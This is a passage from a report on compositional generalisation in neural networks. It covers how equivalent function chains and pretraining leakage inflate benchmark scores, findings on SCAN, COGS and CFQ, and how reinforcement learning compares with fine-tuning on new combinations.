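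One set of tasks removed the equivalences between chains by making each function a random one-to-one substitution table for the 26 letters, so that practically no two chains did the same thing. Direct models learned the training chains perfectly and handled new strings, but scored zero on unseen chains of every length from two to six. Adding a function that does nothing made these models nearly perfect on unseen chains. Six substitutions and one idle function can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but these orders form only 720 groups of seven chains that do the same thing, so a random split puts members of most groups in both the training and test sets.

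The zero scores are not the fault of the support. For one-to-one functions, three seen chains determine a fourth, as three cells do in the two-by-two table. Writing f_a∘f_b for "apply f_b, then f_a", we have

f_a∘f_b = (f_a∘f_c) ∘ (f_d∘f_c)⁻¹ ∘ (f_d∘f_b),

because f_c and f_d cancel with their inverses. A learner that assumed this structure could fill in the missing chains from final outputs alone. The direct models did not find the structure.

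For string functions such as sorting, Pruthi and colleagues had to find the equivalences by experiment. They ran every chain on 1,000 strings and linked two chains if the share of matching outputs reached a set threshold. They grouped the linked chains, then made splits in which the training and test sets shared either none of the groups or all of them. The table shows the direct model's accuracy on unseen chains of six functions.

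| Share of matching outputs that counts as equivalent | No groups shared (%) | All groups shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 70 |
| 50% | 28 | 84 |
| 95% | 84 | 91 |

The bottom row shows that a split can look careful and still fail. There, chains count as equivalent only if they match on 95 per cent of strings, so chains that match on 90 per cent can fall on opposite sides of the split, and the model scores 84 per cent on supposedly new functions. With the strict threshold in the top row, it scores 4 per cent.

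The other property that Pruthi and colleagues varied is *module coverage*, which is how often each function occurs in each position of the chain and next to each of the other functions. They measured the mismatch between training and testing by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), where p is a function's frequency in a position in testing and q is its frequency there in training. If two functions each come first half the time in testing but 90 and 10 per cent of the time in training, the divergence is 0.51. With 99 and 1 per cent it is 1.61, and if one of them never comes first in training, it is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on unseen chains of the length they had trained on, with or without equivalences, but did well on other lengths only when those were close to the training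 length.

Equivalences also affected the step-by-step models. On the string functions, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate steps, which did not happen with the substitution tables. A test of such a model should therefore score the steps as well as the answer.

To test whether the effect reaches practical tasks, Pruthi and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3-8B to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The collection includes different programs that solve the same problem. Further training on some of these programs substantially improved predictions for the others. Predictions for problems missing from that training improved only a little, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. They do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain, because they could not control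 for differences in the programs' length and structure. They propose counting a combination as unseen only if it computes a function that no training combination computes.

### What the language benchmarks found

In Lake and Baroni's SCAN (2018), a network must translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In its best-known test, "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in all kinds of longer commands. The network is then tested on longer commands containing "jump". *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) describes the original result as a catastrophic failure despite high training accuracy. COGS (2020) found a similar gap with English sentences: Transformers and older recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of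 the training kind, but 16 to 35 per cent on the generalisation set.

CFQ (Keysers et al., 2020) is a dataset for testing how well models translate questions into database queries. Its hardest splits keep each word and rule equally common in training and testing but make their combinations as different as possible. Accuracy fell sharply as this difference, called compound divergence, grew.

Later work traced part of these failures to the benchmarks. *ReCOGS* (2023) attributes much of the poor performance on COGS to redundant symbols in the formulas and to requiring the network to predict exact variable numbers, neither of which affects a sentence's meaning. According to Moisio and colleagues, Patel and colleagues (2022) made transformers almost perfect on SCAN's "jump" test by adding more verbs to the training data.

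Researchers also disagreed about whether some of the tests were fair. In one COGS test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects, and the network must then handle them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Geiger and colleagues (2019) had argued that a fair training set must show each operation with every kind of argument it will receive. Moisio and colleagues call this too strict, because people easily understand a familiar kind of phrase in a new place. This report's criterion gives a reason for both positions. The training sentences are compatible with a language that allows such phrases only as objects, so they determine the answer only if we assume that all noun phrases are interchangeable. English speakers have ample evidence for that assumption, but a network trained only on COGS has very little.

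Moisio and colleagues tested whether more evidence would help by adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, in both positions. They never added the tested kind as a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Accuracy on the tested sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, enlarged data | 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2 |
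| The same, also as objects | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4 |

Adding 60 per cent more sentences of the original kinds left the score unchanged, so the size of the data was not the cause. Adding new tenses, which introduce no new kind of noun phrase, made little difference. In 120 variants of SCAN, adding new verbs or new sentence patterns raised accuracy on a held-out verb or pattern from at most 3 per cent to between 60 and 90 per cent.

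These variants also undermine compound divergence as a measure of difficulty. Adding variety to the training data increased its divergence from the test set, but accuracy also rose. A single distance between the training and test sets does not indicate whether the added training combinations support the answer.

### Where language models stand

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* gives recent scores for two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both from 2024 and far smaller than today's leading models. Fu and Liu first trained each model to imitate correct answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. In the simplest version, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it is completely right and 0 otherwise.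 The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model and training | SCAN, longer commands | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | CFQ, hardest splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuning | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, with reinforcement learning | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 80.5 |

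The COGS and CFQ scores are much higher than the original networks' scores on COGS, but the longer SCAN commands remain hard. These commands require outputs longer than any in training, so they test generalisation to longer outputs as well as to new combinations.

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, mostly by one to three points. A second version of the reward, which also gave credit for the right parts and the right pattern, did about equally well overall, though it raised Llama's score on longer commands to 23.4. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* also reports that the fine-tuned models did about as well as those trained with reinforcement learning when a model could submit many answers and needed only one to be correct. The fine-tuned models could therefore often produce the right answer but ranked a familiar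 training pattern above it. A test that records only one answer per question cannot distinguish this from being unable to produce the right answer.

The gains were larger in experiments by Kong and colleagues, who trained language models on chains of string functions with written intermediate steps. The experiments used 24 functions and 10 rules for passing results between steps. The table shows accuracy on chains of two and three functions. The unseen chains did not appear in either stage of training.

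| Training | Seen, two | Seen, three | Unseen, two | Unseen, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91% | 83% | 30% | 22% |
| With reinforcement learning | 99% | 98% | 67% | 55% |
| Four functions missing from fine-tuning | 90% | 84% | 24% | 15% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% | 52% | 36% |

After reinforcement learning, the missing functions made almost no difference on seen chains but mattered on unseen ones. Kong and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on worked examples teaches the model the functions but leaves each one tied to the functions that usually appear next to it. Reinforcement learning then has the model try other sequences and strengthens those that succeed. It can only strengthen steps that the model already takes some of the time, so it does not make up for functions missing from the examples.

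One theorem gives a condition for a model to recombine what it has learned correctly. Whenever several choices meet at one step of a new problem, training must contain a compatible example of them meeting. The condition for hierarchies of modules is similar: each module's inputs must have occurred in training. Results from an experiment with chains of four functions are consistent with the theorem. After fine-tuning on chains of three, a model got 4.8 per cent of the chains of four right. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6 per cent. Training on single functions gives no practice in passing one function's output to another. Generalisation was best when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used entirely different chains.

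These tasks resemble those of Pruthi and colleagues, so a test set for these tasks also needs a check for equivalent chains. Written steps may explain part of the difference from the direct models, which never learned to produce intermediate results.

### Leakage from pretraining

A benchmark can keep a combination out of fine-tuning but not out of a language model's pretraining text. Sathi and Tiwari (2026) write in *ORDER* that modern language models largely succeed on SCAN because its rules appear in ordinary text. "Twice", "left" and "after" mean roughly the same in SCAN as in English, and English text already combines them with verbs of every kind. Sathi and Tiwari take this explanation from earlier work and do not test it. It fits the effect of adding verbs to SCAN. If it is right, models succeed on SCAN because their training support was wide, which is not evidence that they could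 succeed without it.

Results are worse when the prompt contains only a few examples. In *MC2*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) gave advanced language models only the theoretical minimum number of examples needed to cover the parts of a new question, and the models did not reliably translate the question into a formal query.

One way to prevent leakage is to train and test the model on an invented subject. Sathi and Tiwari wrote roughly 342,000 tokens of text on a fictional physics in which an object's colour, shape, size and texture determine how dangerous it is near other objects. Each test scene contains several objects, and the model must list the order in which a robot can safely move them. The score is the share of object pairs in the right order, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Of the 253 scenes, 70 appeared in the training text and 183 did not.

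GPT-4.1, a large model that had not been trained on the invented text, scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The best small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 0.81 on the unseen scenes after further training on the text. Its score rose by 0.26 on both seen and unseen scenes. If it had only memorised scenes, its score should have risen far more on the seen ones. Some other versions of the same model stayed near 0.55 on unseen scenes, so the training method mattered a great deal.

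The result is a limited test of new combinations because the training text describes how pairs of properties interact. The unseen scenes therefore require the model to combine rules from the text, but not to infer interactions missing from it. The reference answers may also contain mistakes, since GPT-4.1 generated them. An invented world does at least guarantee a complete list of seen combinations, even when nobody can inspect the model's training data.
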